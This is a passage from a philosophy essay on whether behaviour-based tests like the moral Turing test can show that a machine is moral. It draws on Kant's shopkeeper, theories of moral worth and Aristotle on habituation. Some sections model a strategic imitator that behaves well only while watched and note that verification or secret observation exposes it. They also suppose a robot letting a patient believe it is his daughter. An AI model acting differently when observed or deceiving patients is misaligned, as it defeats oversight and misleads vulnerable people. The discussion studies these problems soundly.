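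These experiments concern people who think about the cost to themselves. A doctor who thinks hard about which of two patients needs a bed more urgently does not seem suspicious, and we would worry if she didn't think about it. So Arnold and Scheutz are right that sophisticated reasons can show deviousness, but only some reasons arouse that suspicion. The nephew's answers also add up to evidence that he is a moral agent, though they don't show whether he is a good one.

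The premise about pretending to be human is weaker. The interrogator in Turing's game knows that one of the players is a machine and has accepted that it may fool her, so a machine that claims to have hair is closer to bluffing at poker than to lying. Its willingness to play is poor evidence of bad character, and in the cMTT it doesn't have to pretend at all.

The complaint has more force outside the test. A robot that looked after a confused patient and let him believe it was his daughter would be deceiving someone who hadn't agreed to be deceived. Engineers who trained a machine to pass for human would give it the skill needed for this deception. That is a good reason not to build such a machine, but it doesn't show that the test's result would be wrong.

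### When a moral test would be over

An hour's conversation about sonnets can be enough to show that a candidate understands them. It is much less clear when we have seen enough of someone to call her good. We might want to know how she treats people she dislikes, and whether she keeps a promise that falls due in ten years.

But some moral judgements concern a single act rather than a whole life. A court can convict a man of one theft without examining the rest of his conduct, and we can say that someone did the right thing on Tuesday while knowing little about her. Tests of thinking also examine only a small sample of what the candidate could say. Arnold and Scheutz's premise is therefore true of judgements about character, but not of all moral judgements.

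Even so, a sample of answers supports a firmer prediction than a sample of good deeds does. Someone who understands long division today will almost certainly understand it tomorrow, because understanding it is not a choice, but someone who has kept every promise so far can still choose to break the next one. Aristotle drew a related contrast between skill and virtue.

The MTT relies on an agent's stated reasons and the cMTT on descriptions of its actions, so Arnold and Scheutz's point that neither reasons nor actions reveal the other counts against both tests. The two could be combined by letting the judge question an agent about things it has really done. This would expose some impostors, such as a nephew who talks movingly about his aunt but never visits her, or one who visits but has no idea what she might need. It would not expose a nephew who visits every Sunday and explains himself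 well but wants her money, because his words and actions are both right.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple probability calculation shows why a clever imitator is hard to catch and how much that depends on his incentives. The figures are made up, and the calculation treats each answer or act as a separate trial.

Suppose that a candidate is equally likely to be a thinker or a bluffer. A thinker answers each follow-up question correctly with probability 0.95, and a bluffer, who has memorised some material, with probability 0.70. The chance that a thinker gets ten questions right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. For a bluffer it is about 0.028. Ten correct answers are therefore about 21 times as likely to come from a thinker, and the probability that the candidate is a thinker rises from 50 to about 95 per cent.

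Now suppose that an agent is equally likely to be good or to be a strategic imitator who knows that people are watching. The good agent acts well with probability 0.98, since even good people lapse. The imitator acts well with probability 0.97, since he has every reason to behave while watched. The chance of a hundred good acts in a row is about 0.13 for the good agent and 0.048 for the imitator, so after such a run the probability that the agent is good is still only about 74 per cent. It would take nearly 300 good acts without a lapse to reach the 95 per cent that the thinker reached with ten answers.

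Then the agent betrays a friend for money. Suppose that a good agent would do this on one occasion in 2,500 and an imitator on one in 100, and that these betrayals are included in the 2 per cent of occasions on which a good agent lapses and the 3 per cent on which an imitator does. An imitator is then 25 times as likely to betray a friend, so the probability that the agent is good falls from 74 to about 10 per cent. The agent would need more than 300 further good acts to bring it back to 74 per cent.

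This helps explain how one act can change our view of everything the agent did before it. The hundred good acts still count slightly in the agent's favour, but they were always weak evidence, because an imitator would have done nearly all of them too.

Progress is slow because the imitator has an incentive to behave well, not because of anything peculiar to morality. Suppose that an imitator who believed nobody was watching would act well only 70 per cent of the time. If we watched secretly, ten good acts would make us about 97 per cent sure that an agent was good. Thought also becomes hard to test if the bluffer is good enough. A bluffer who answered correctly 94 per cent of the time would leave us only about 74 per cent sure after a hundred correct answers, just as in the moral case. With a perfect bluffer, such as Block's machine with its stored conversations, we would stay at 50 per cent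 however many correct answers we heard.

Arnold and Scheutz's contrast therefore depends on thought being hard to fake. It usually is, because the easiest way to answer unexpected questions about a subject is to understand it. Looking honest to witnesses is much simpler, because an agent only needs to behave honestly while they are present.

### How much one bad act counts

Psychologists have found that many people reason in roughly this way. Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues (2017), in *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, describe earlier experiments by Reeder and colleagues. Participants thought that a very unintelligent person could hardly pass for a highly intelligent one, but that a very dishonest person was quite likely to try to act very honestly for a reward. They expected a very honest person to be much less willing to try to act very dishonestly.

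If that is right, we should learn less about people's morality from good conduct than from bad, but more about their ability from good performance than from bad. Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov, in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, trace both patterns to people giving more weight to behaviour they think is rare. People see great ability and immoral conduct as rare, so they give a lot of weight to a chess player's brilliant move or a cashier's theft. This fits the illustration, because if nearly everybody does something, imitators must do it nearly as often as good people, and seeing it can't do much to tell them apart.

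*A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* reviews another explanation, that bad acts reveal more about a person because good acts can serve manipulative purposes. It also describes a subtler version, in which people attribute good acts to social pressure, since society encourages helpfulness, and bad acts to character. On both accounts, good acts reveal less because many different kinds of people have reasons to do them.

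However, Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017), in *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, tried to reproduce these patterns in a more lifelike setting and could not. In their first experiment, 72 students imagined moving to a new area and read about eight neighbours, learning ten things about each, one at a time. Half of the neighbours behaved mostly warmly and half mostly coldly. On a 100-point scale, the students' ratings rose by about 19 points for the warm neighbours and fell by about 22 for the cold ones, but the difference between the rise and the fall was not significant. When the students predicted what the neighbours would do next, past warmth influenced them more than past coldness did, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

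But the cold acts in this experiment were fairly minor. One neighbour was late to a meeting and blamed the bus, which had been on time, and another stopped calling a friend who had developed a drinking problem. "Warmth" covers friendliness as well as morality. The results are a good reason to doubt that every bad act outweighs a good one, but we can learn little from them about the grave betrayals that Arnold and Scheutz have in mind.

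A more direct objection to their premise is that good people fail too, and we don't usually decide that they were frauds all along. Rusconi and colleagues found that both Italian and American participants thought a fair person more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person to behave fairly. The researchers suggest that people expect this to protect themselves, because it is safer to expect too little of a decent person than to trust a bad one.

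The illustration can allow for ordinary lapses. Apart from betrayals, the good agent lapses on 1.96 per cent of occasions and the imitator on 2 per cent. An ordinary lapse after the hundred good acts would therefore lower the probability that the agent is good by less than half a percentage point. If we had started out 99 per cent sure that a friend was good, perhaps because we had seen her keep her word at great personal sacrifice, we would still be about 80 per cent sure after the same betrayal.

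The illustration also allows for only two kinds of agent. Someone who betrays a friend may have been sincerely kind before she gave in to fear or changed for the worse, and her earlier conduct would still deserve credit. Arnold and Scheutz need only claim that a grave failure can make us see earlier conduct differently. That seems right, but the failure doesn't prove that the earlier conduct was fake. Bad impressions may also be easier to repair than the illustration suggests. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* cites research in which healthy participants changed their minds faster about people who had behaved badly than about people who had behaved well.

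An absurd mistake can also sharply reduce our confidence that an agent can think. Suppose that the candidate who discussed the sonnet well then says, and means, that Shakespeare wrote it last Tuesday. If a bluffer is also 25 times likelier than a thinker to give this answer, the probability that the candidate is a thinker drops from 95 to about 46 per cent. But confidence recovers faster for thought than for morality. About eleven more correct answers would restore our confidence in the thinker, while the agent who betrayed a friend needed more than 300 good acts.

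### Verifying how a machine decides

Arnold and Scheutz would replace the moral Turing test with verification. Designers would have to build a machine whose reasoning other people can inspect and reliably use to predict what it will do. The machine would represent its decisions explicitly in terms of norms, meaning rules about what it must, may and must not do.

To pass the Moral Turing Test (MTT), a robot that brings painkillers to hospital patients would have to talk about pain relief as convincingly as a person. Under verification, an inspector would look for two rules in the robot: it must never give a drug without a nurse's permission, and it must call for help when a patient is in pain. She would check which rule takes priority if no nurse answers, and confirm that the robot's actions follow from its recorded rules.

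This deals with several of the problems. The robot has no need to pretend to be human. The reasons it records are the ones that produce its actions, so it can't act for one reason and offer another. The inspector can also work out what the robot would do in situations that haven't arisen, which she couldn't do from any finite list of past actions. And she can hold the robot to the highest standard it can meet, whereas Arnold and Scheutz complain that the MTT lets a machine pass with worse moral performance than it is capable of.

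Verification still requires somebody to choose the norms, so the old disagreements between moral theories return. Génova and colleagues point out that when a machine learns its behaviour from examples, the result is a formula that nobody can justify except by its success rate, which leaves an inspector with no rules to read. They also cite a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will harm people. The same kind of limit applies to predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. This limit doesn't prevent engineers from verifying a particular robot that they have kept simple enough to check, but they have to plan for verification from the start.

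We can't verify people in this way either. We can't inspect the norms a neighbour acts on, and her own account of her motives may be mistaken. Yet we believe that some of our neighbours are good. If we had to verify that people were moral before counting them as moral, we would have to give up that belief. Turing made the same reply to Jefferson about thought.

Arnold and Scheutz can reply that their standard is for machines, which engineers can design to be open to inspection. It is reasonable to ask for better evidence when it is available, especially before a robot dispenses drugs. This is a good reply for a hospital deciding whether to trust the robot, but it doesn't establish whether a robot that passes inspection is moral. An engineer can verify that a lift reliably follows a rule never to move with its doors open, but nobody gives the lift moral credit for following it.

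## Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest for profit

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant gave the example of a shopkeeper who never cheats his customers because honesty is good for profit. Most people give such a shopkeeper little moral credit. Kant used him to argue that a right act earns moral credit only if the agent does it from the right motive. If Kant was correct, an imitation of morality lacks that motive.

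### Conformity with duty and acting from duty

Kant's shopkeeper doesn't overcharge inexperienced customers. He has one fixed price for everyone, so a child can buy from him as cheaply as anybody else. But where there is plenty of trade, a prudent shopkeeper does this anyway, because it is good for business. Kant concludes that fair prices are not enough reason to believe that the shopkeeper acts from principles of honesty.

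In Kant's terms, the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty, because he does what duty requires. He does not act from duty, which would mean doing it because duty requires it. He might also have charged fair prices because he was too fond of his customers to favour any of them. Kant calls such a motive an immediate inclination, but sees no reason to assume that the shopkeeper has it.

The philosopher David Velleman contrasts two shopkeepers. One gives correct change because he wants to attract customers. The other would prefer to shortchange them, and refrains only because morality forbids it. On Kant's view, only the reluctant shopkeeper's honesty has moral worth.

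The profit-seeker may still be acting rightly. As Arpaly points out in *Moral Worth* (2002), even utilitarians can separate whether an act is right from how much credit the agent deserves for it. John Stuart Mill thought the motive makes no difference to whether an act is right but a great difference to what we should think of the agent. So people can use Kant's distinction without accepting the rest of his theory.

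The shopkeeper is also a moral agent, since he knows what honesty requires and we could blame him if he cheated. He is a strategic imitator, because he is honest to keep a reputation that brings in customers.

### When cheating a child becomes safe

Kant says that when right conduct has a non-moral source, its rightness is "contingent and precarious", because such a source will produce right acts now and then, but more often wrong ones.

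Suppose a jar of honey costs £4, and the shopkeeper could charge a child £7 without her noticing. If she lives nearby, there may be a one-in-five chance that her parents will find out and tell the neighbours, which would cost him £100 in lost trade. Cheating her would gain him £3 but cost him £20 on average, so he charges £4. The next child's family is on holiday and leaving town that evening, so the chance of losing that trade is only one in a hundred. Cheating her would still gain him £3 but cost him only £1 on average, so he charges her £7.

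Cheating the second child is wrong for the same reason cheating the first would have been. Only the risk to the shopkeeper has changed. He was honest with the first child because honesty happened to serve his interests.

A more cautious shopkeeper might not do this calculation for every customer. Kant asks whether a person in trouble may make a promise that he doesn't intend to keep. It may be prudent never to do so, because the consequences of a lie are hard to foresee and losing people's trust can hurt the liar more than the lie helps him. The shopkeeper might decide for similar reasons that one price for everyone is safest, and the child on holiday would then pay £4 as well. But he would still be following the policy because he worried about the consequences, and Kant observes that abandoning a prudent policy can sometimes be very profitable. A large enough profit would give the shopkeeper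 a reason to abandon his. Someone who is truthful from duty already has a reason not to lie, without having to consider the consequences.

### Whether good conduct in changed circumstances is enough

An investigator could test the shopkeeper by sending in children who seem to be strangers and watching what he charges them. If honesty required only good conduct in enough different circumstances, a criterion based on behaviour could in principle identify honest people.

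The American philosopher Barbara Herman gave a well-known explanation of the shopkeeper's failing in a 1981 article. According to Pomona College's course notes on the article, she argued that his motive does not reliably produce right acts, because he would cheat if he could get away with it.

Arpaly thinks that unreliability can't be the whole explanation. She imagines a world in which an invisible hand makes the pursuit of profit reliably lead to right acts. The shopkeeper in that world would never cheat a child, but his honesty would still seem accidental. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Lolita* for the scandal. This reader has chosen a superb book, but for a reason unrelated to its quality. The shopkeeper likewise charges fair prices for a reason that has nothing to do with what makes them right.

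A defender of the test could ask what this shopkeeper would do if honesty stopped paying, even if it never will. He would cheat. But this question would not expose a man who is honest only because it makes him feel superior to his neighbours, and who values this feeling above any amount of money. He would charge the child on holiday £4 even if he were certain that nobody would find out. We could make him cheat only by changing what he wants, but a sincerely honest woman would also cheat if we took away her concern for honesty. We could use the test to tell the two apart only if we already knew what each wanted and which of those wants was a moral one.

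A sincere person can also fail the test. Suppose a woman has always charged fair prices because her customers trust her, but overcharges a tourist on the day she can't afford her son's medicine. It would be strange to conclude that she had never cared about her customers. Arpaly allows for such people by treating moral concern as a matter of degree. She describes one benefactor who would go on helping others through severe depression, and another who helps only while she has no serious troubles of her own. Both help for moral reasons, but the first cares more, so Arpaly gives the first more praise without calling the second a fraud.

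She therefore treats a long record of good conduct as evidence of deep concern, not as the thing that deserves praise. Her example is Steve, a teacher who hasn't missed a class in twenty-six years. This normally suggests that he is devoted to his students. But perhaps he follows a work ethic so blindly that he would have been just as punctual managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory. In that case, his attendance wouldn't reflect especially well on him. Changing the circumstances can show whether Steve acts from devotion or from his work ethic, but it doesn't follow that his good conduct in all those circumstances is what makes him good.

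### The person who helps out of sympathy

Kant's view of the shopkeeper is easy to accept, but he applies the same distinction to people most of us admire. Some people, he says, are so sympathetic that they enjoy making others happy, without any selfish purpose. He thinks their help, however amiable, has no true moral worth. He compares their sympathy to a love of honour, which deserves praise and encouragement when it happens to serve the common good, but not esteem.

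Kant then imagines that grief overwhelms one of these people, so that others' troubles no longer move him. If he makes himself help anyway, solely from duty, his act has moral worth for the first time. The same is true of a man who is cold by temperament and helps because he ought to. Many readers object that Kant seems to prefer grudging help to affectionate help.

Herman defends part of Kant's view by arguing that sympathy is unreliable too. A sympathetic man sees someone struggling with a heavy box and wants to help. If the box is full of stolen art, he will want to help just as much, even though he shouldn't help. The Pomona notes fairly object that a sympathetic person can also feel for the victims of the theft. They add that a sense of duty can mislead people as well. Someone might think it her duty to send famine aid, and send so much that she ruins the farmers in the country she meant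 to help. If reliability were the only issue, duty would not have a clear advantage over sympathy.

On Herman's positive account, ordinary people's acts have moral worth more often than Kant's examples suggest. She holds that a right act has moral worth only if the agent's interest in doing right makes it no accident that the act is right. This interest usually limits other motives, much as a wish to save money limits which car someone will buy. An honest shopkeeper can therefore want to make a profit, as long as she is committed to rejecting any wrong way of making it. If duty and profit both favour the fair price, her act has moral worth when duty is her primary motive.

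It isn't obvious what makes a motive primary. Ferguson, in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, contrasts Herman's reading with Richard Henson's earlier one, on which an act has moral worth if duty alone would have been enough to produce it. He also reports Noa Latham's objection that we can't make sense of an agent who has several motives but is moved by only one of them.

Neither reading deals easily with a shopkeeper who has always wanted to charge fair prices but feared bankruptcy, and is delighted to discover that fairness is profitable. She would not have charged fair prices without the profit, so duty alone was not enough. But she seems to deserve more credit than a competitor who cares only about money. Arpaly makes this point with a student who has long wanted to take calculus but doubts her abilities, and finally enrols when it will count towards a degree requirement. Her professor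 would be unfair to treat her like a student who is there only because he has to be. People can act from mixed motives, and Arpaly thinks we should judge them accordingly.

### Acting for the reasons that make an act right

Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, divide most theories of moral worth into two camps. Herman's camp holds that an act has moral worth if the agent does it because it is right, while the other, which includes Arpaly and Markovits, holds that it has moral worth if the agent does it because of the features that make it right. Markovits's *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010) examines the idea that a right act has moral worth only if the agent does it for the right reasons.

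The two camps agree about the shopkeeper, who cares neither about doing right nor about what makes a fair price right. But they can disagree about the sympathetic helper. If a man's hunger makes it right to feed him, then someone who feeds him because he is hungry acts for exactly the right reason, whether or not she thinks about duty. A strict Kantian could reply that the hunger makes it right only because of some more basic principle, and that she must act on that principle. *Moral Worth and Normative Ethics* argues in the opposite direction, from judgements about which acts have moral worth, including acts of altruism, to the conclusion that well-being is one of at least two important factors that make acts right.

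Arpaly admits that a full account of moral worth requires knowing what makes acts right. Moral theories have long disagreed about this. Allen and colleagues hoped their moral Turing test would avoid the dispute, but the dispute affects even whose motives count as moral.

### Huckleberry Finn

The camps disagree most clearly about Huck, the hero of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, though he believes this is wrong. Everyone he knows regards a slave as property, so he thinks he is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done him harm. He tries to find an excuse for helping Jim and fails. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance he can't do it. He concludes that he is weak and might as well give up trying to be good.

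Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) made Huck famous among philosophers. Bennett used Huck, the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler and the theologian Jonathan Edwards to discuss how sympathy relates to bad moral principles. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) quotes Bennett's claim that sympathy can also conflict with good moralities "like yours and mine". It adds that a victory for sympathy may be a good thing but is also a victory of irrationality over reason.

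According to Arpaly, Bennett sees Huck as soft-hearted and squeamish, a racist boy who does something good by accident. She agrees that Huck would deserve no moral praise if a mere reflex had stopped him from betraying Jim, like the one that makes people warm to animals with big eyes. But she prefers to see him as "a good boy with imperfect knowledge". On the raft, Huck keeps noticing that Jim talks, hopes and worries much as he does. He even apologises to Jim, which his society would consider unthinkable. Huck never concludes that Jim is his equal, but he increasingly treats him as one. On this reading, he can't betray Jim because Jim is a person, the same fact that would make the betrayal wrong.

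She compares Huck with Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, whose diaries describe moments of compassion for the regime's victims, which he attributed to tiredness and stress. If he had let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany in one of those moments, for the same reason that Huck acted, he would have deserved hardly any praise, because he usually suppressed such compassion easily. Huck's concern for Jim, by contrast, is strong enough to overcome everything he believes about right and wrong.

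Herman's account gives Huck no credit, because his interest in doing right pulls him towards betraying Jim. Paulina Sliwa, whom Tal and Tierney group with Herman, reaches the same verdict by requiring that the agent care about doing what is right and know that this act is right. Huck does not know this. Zoë Johnson King also argues that people who respond to the features that make an act right, without realising that they make it right, may still be doing the right thing by accident. This view has some merit, since an archer who aims at a tree and hits the target deserves no credit for the shot, and Huck was trying to do right when he decided to turn Jim in.

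The comparison with the archer assumes that Huck was aiming at whatever he would have called right, which Arpaly denies. She thinks people can act for a reason without knowing that they do. She also argues that wanting to do right is not enough for moral worth. Her example is Ron, an extremist who would like to kill Tamara. He thinks that killing people is generally acceptable but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong, and he spares her because she is Jewish. He wants to do the right thing and does it, but for a morally irrelevant reason. Sliwa can answer that Ron doesn't know that sparing Tamara is right, since his belief is true only by luck. This seems a good answer about Ron, but Sliwa must still deny Huck any credit.

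I find Arpaly's verdict on Huck more convincing, at least if her reading of his motives is correct. Someone whose respect for another person survives everything he has learned about slavery seems better than someone who does right only because he learned the right rules. People often go further and say that something is wrong with wanting to do right as such, a complaint discussed in *One Desire Too Many*. A shopkeeper who gave a child her correct change only because it was right, with no concern for the child, might strike us as cold. But Arpaly concedes that Huck would be a better person with better principles. A boy who relies on what he happens to notice about his friends may do terrible things to strangers.

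The accounts therefore disagree about whose conduct merely resembles morality. For Kant, the sympathetic helper's conduct lacks moral worth, as the shopkeeper's does. For Herman and Sliwa, Huck's conduct also lacks it. For Arpaly, Huck's conduct is genuinely moral and Ron's is not, although Ron sincerely believes he is acting morally. The helper, Huck and Ron are not strategic imitators, since none of them is pretending. Questioning Huck wouldn't help much either. If an interrogator asked him why he had helped Jim, he would say he had done wrong and was too weak to do better, while the shopkeeper could give an excellent speech about fair prices.

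### Motives that nobody can see

Even if philosophers agreed on which motive matters, we would still have to find out who has it. Kant thought it "absolutely impossible" to establish from experience, with complete certainty, that anyone had ever done a dutiful act on moral grounds alone. Moral worth depends on the inner principles behind people's actions, which we can't see.

We can't be certain of our own motives either. Suppose a shopkeeper badly needs some money but chases after a customer to return it. She examines her motives and finds nothing except duty that could have moved her to make such a sacrifice. Kant says this doesn't prove that duty moved her. The real cause may have been a hidden impulse of self-love, such as a wish to admire herself, and people like to credit themselves with nobler motives than they have. He adds that someone who observes human conduct coolly may at times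 doubt whether true virtue exists anywhere.

A distinction can be useful even if nobody can apply it with certainty. Kant denies only that we can be certain of a motive, and most of our judgements about people are uncertain. The shopkeeper who charged the child on holiday £7 gave us strong evidence that he had been honest for profit. If he had charged her £4 when he was sure that he could get away with more, we would have had some evidence, though not proof, that he cared about something other than profit. There can also be a fact about his motive that nobody ever discovers, just as there is a fact about who committed an unsolved murder.

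Latham's objection threatens the distinction more seriously than our uncertainty does. If a shopkeeper wants both to be fair and to make money, and both motives favour the same price, there may be no fact about which moved her. Then we couldn't sort her act into one of Kant's two classes even if we could read her mind. The distinction would still apply to people who care only about profit, and to those who act rightly even when it badly harms all their other interests. For the many people in between, it seems better to ask, as Arpaly does, how much they care about what makes an act right than to look for a single deciding motive.

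Kant did not think his doubts about motives weakened the claims of duty. He says morality requires us to be honest with our friends even if there has never been an honest friend. He also warns against deriving morality from examples, because we need principles to judge which examples are worth following. He accepts that good examples can encourage us by showing that what morality requires is possible, but says that "in morality there is no imitation". An apprentice who had only copied the shopkeeper's fixed prices would not know what to do when a child came in who could safely be cheated.

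## Aristotle's learner, who acts well before having the virtue

An apprentice who only copies his master's fixed prices is not yet honest. He may lack a settled character, or an understanding of why fair prices are fair. But he may become honest by charging fair prices for years under a master who corrects his mistakes. Aristotle thought that nobody becomes good without this kind of practice. Kant's shopkeeper, by contrast, is honest for profit and may never care about honesty.

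### If we become just by doing just acts

Aristotle holds in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just acts. He then raises the puzzle of how this is possible, since someone who does just acts seems to be just already, in the way that someone who writes grammatically seems to be a grammarian already.

Aristotle first answers that the inference fails even for grammar. A man may write something correctly by chance or because someone else prompted him. He is a grammarian only if he writes correctly from his own knowledge of grammar.

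Suppose six-year-old Clara splits a cake equally with her brother because her father told her to. A just person would have split it the same way, so the act is just. But Clara is like the man who wrote correctly at someone else's prompting. Russell (2023) thinks Aristotle is describing something ordinary, since we learn to play an instrument as experts do by first playing it as beginners do.

Scholars usually take the puzzle to be how a learner can do virtuous acts at all. Margaret Hampson, in *Aristotle and the necessity of habituation* (2021), argues that Aristotle is instead defending the need for practice against the assumption that virtue consists only in virtuous action. If that were true, Clara would already be just once she had cut the cake, and would have nothing left to practise. On Hampson's reading, then, Aristotle was already arguing against something close to a performance-based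 criterion of morality.

His second answer is that acting justly takes more than doing a just act. The agent must also know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and stable character. Clara knows that she is cutting equal pieces, but she does it to please her father and might not do it if he left the room. Kant's shopkeeper knows what he is doing and may be very consistent, but he doesn't choose fair prices for their own sake.

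The requirement of a firm character is the most controversial. Suppose a miser pays a neighbour's rent one month, simply because the neighbour needs it, and never does anything like it again. Arpaly could credit him for the gift, since he responded to what made it right. Aristotle would call the gift generous but deny that the miser gave it as a generous man would. *Virtue, habituation, and voluntariness* (2026) criticises Aristotle's conception of learning by doing, as Rachana Kamtekar interprets it, for leaving no room for virtuous acts done out of character, as the miser's gift seems to be. But whether an act deserves credit and whether the agent has a virtue are separate questions, and a firm character seems necessary only for the virtue. Kamtekar, in *Aristotle contra Plato on the Voluntariness of Vice*, finds a similar distinction in Aristotle between performing actions of a certain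 type and having a character of that type.

### A good table and a good deed

Aristotle also thinks that the virtues differ from the arts, meaning skills such as building and music. He holds that the products of an art have their goodness in themselves. A table is good if it is level and strong, even if a novice made it by luck, and a buyer doesn't need to know the maker's reasons. But measuring the pieces of cake isn't enough to show whether Clara acted justly.

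A perfect copy of a master's table is therefore as good as the original. Copying a just person's conduct perfectly also does some good, because Clara's brother gets his half, but it doesn't show whether the person copying is just. This is an early reason to think that imitation settles less in morality than in skill.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because it sets the product of a skill against the character of an agent. A good table doesn't prove that its maker is a skilled joiner either, as Aristotle conceded with his example of the grammarian. But he thinks a joiner needs only knowledge to possess the art, whereas for virtue he says that knowledge counts for little or nothing and that choice and character are all-important.

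Elsewhere in the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that deliberate mistakes are better than accidental ones in an art, but worse in matters of virtue. A grammarian who misspells a word as a joke is still a grammarian, but a shopkeeper who shortchanges a customer on purpose is worse than one who miscounts. An examiner can therefore find out whether a candidate knows grammar without asking whether she will always choose to use it, but to find out whether someone is just, we need to know what she would choose and why.

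Aristotle's conditions at least outline what an imitation of morality would have to match, something Arnold and Scheutz think nobody can specify. But Aristotle explains just acts as those a just person would do, so anyone applying his conditions must already be able to recognise a just person.

### People who recite what they know

Aristotle thought that other things besides virtue could be imitated. In Book 7 of the *Ethics*, he discusses people who lack self-control, such as a man who believes he shouldn't eat sweets and eats them anyway. He wants to explain how anyone can act against what he knows.

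Aristotle thinks that people act on a general belief combined with a particular one. Suppose a man believes that he shouldn't taste sweet things, and sees that the thing in front of him is sweet. Together these beliefs should make him leave it alone. But he also believes that sweet things are pleasant, and his appetite moves him towards it before his better judgement has any effect. He may say "I shouldn't be eating this" while he eats it. Aristotle compares him to an actor, and to a drunk man reciting the verses of the philosopher Empedocles. He adds that students who have just begun a subject can string its phrases together without yet knowing it, because knowledge has to become part of a person, which takes time.

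Fluent words can therefore be poor evidence of both thought and virtue. But the student and the man with the sweets need different tests. If the student has memorised a proof about one triangle, a question about another will show that he doesn't understand it. The man with the sweets might answer every question about his diet correctly when he isn't hungry, so we would learn more by offering him sweets and seeing what he does. Aristotle says later in the same book that practical wisdom, the ability to judge well how to act, requires being able to act and not only to know.

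### How practice can change a motive

To be of much use, Clara's practice has to change what she cares about, not just make her quicker at cutting cakes. The best-known account of how this happens is Burnyeat's *Aristotle on learning to be good* (1980).

Clara at first believes that equal shares are fair because her father tells her so and she trusts him. Burnyeat, following Aristotle, says that she then has "the that" without "the because", meaning that she believes equal shares are fair without understanding why. Her father also has to get her to share, because only by sharing will she discover that he was right. Burnyeat thinks that pleasure explains how she discovers this. For Aristotle, a man who abstains from bodily pleasures and enjoys doing so is temperate, while one who abstains resentfully is not. Similarly, Clara has made her father's judgement her own when she enjoys sharing because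 it is fair, and not just because he praises her.

She still doesn't have the virtue of justice, which requires the practical wisdom to work out what to do in unfamiliar circumstances. Burnyeat emphasises that Aristotle did not think anyone could reduce justice to neat rules. If Clara's brother had missed lunch, it might be fair to give him the bigger piece, and a girl who had learned only to halve cakes would not see this. As Smith (1988) explains, Burnyeat claims that a good upbringing supplies a certain sort of knowledge as well as habits.

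Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), compares acquiring a virtue to learning a practical skill such as building. An apprentice starts by copying a builder, but he has to work out which parts of the builder's method matter, or he will copy the bad habits along with the good. In time he can handle jobs that his teacher never showed him. Annas (2023) describes virtue as the result of "selective and intelligent habituation", guided by people who already have it. She adds that when we are old enough to reflect, we can revise what we learned from our culture, which matters because a culture may admire the wrong people.

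Hampson (2021), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, distinguishes imitation that only produces an appearance from imitation that changes the imitator. Her example of the first kind is Tom Ripley, the fictional impostor who copies another man to deceive people. In the second kind, which she calls emulation, the learner attends to what a good person does, considers what acting like that would mean in her own life, and tries to see things as that person does. A child who does this may notice that her pocket money could help someone else. Hampson acknowledges that Aristotle never says we become virtuous by imitating a virtuous person, and that he doesn't use the Greek word for imitation in his account of moral development. Another difficulty is that a child can't easily adopt a point of view she has never had, but Hampson replies that adults can point out what the child would otherwise miss.

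Learners can acquire a virtue without trying to improve their characters. Snow (2023) gives the example of a trainee nurse who follows a handbook's advice on making patients comfortable. If she does so often enough, she may become kind without having set out to.

### Why no single moment marks the change

Burnyeat's account raises a problem, because if Clara can enjoy fairness only once she loves it, enjoying it can't be what taught her to love it. The philosophers John Cooper and Sarah Broadie make this kind of objection, according to a review of Marta Jimenez's book *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good*. Jimenez replies that learners have some love of what is noble from the start, and that shame helps it grow. If Clara feels ashamed of grabbing the bigger piece, she already cares a little about what sort of person she is. So she can sometimes act from the right motive, to some degree,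 before she has the virtue. In an earlier article, *Aristotle on Becoming Virtuous by Doing Virtuous Actions* (2016), Jimenez argued that learners must act from this motive for their practice to work.

Hampson disagrees in *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle*. She thinks people can start with other motives, because doing virtuous acts lets them discover something they wouldn't learn by watching others, and this can change what motivates them. Aristotle also says that nature gives us only the capacity to acquire the virtues, which the reviewer of Jimenez's book takes as evidence against an inborn love of the noble. Hampson's view seems closer to ordinary experience, since many people first volunteered because a school required it and later came to care about the work. But a child who felt nothing about fairness would probably not discover much by dividing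 cakes fairly.

On both views the change can be gradual. At eight, Clara may share partly for praise and partly because it is fair. At twelve, she may share for the right reason except when she is tired or angry, and at twenty she may do it reliably. Her understanding, motives and steadiness may improve at different speeds. Picking the day she became just would be as arbitrary as picking the day a language student became fluent.

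There is still a large difference between Clara at six and Clara at twenty, as there is between a beginner and a fluent speaker. But there may be no definite answer to whether her fairness at twelve is real or an imitation, even for someone who knows everything about her motives.

### Acting rightly on someone else's word

Some adults also do the right thing only because somebody told them to. Aristotle quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranked the man who knows everything for himself first, the man who accepts good advice second, and the man who does neither last. Burnyeat thinks Aristotle meant the ranking seriously.

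Alison Hills explains what the second man is missing in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Her example is Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. For Hills, moral understanding is a set of abilities. Someone who has it can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons, both in this case and in similar ones. If Eleanor next wonders whether to buy leather shoes, she will have to ask her friend again.

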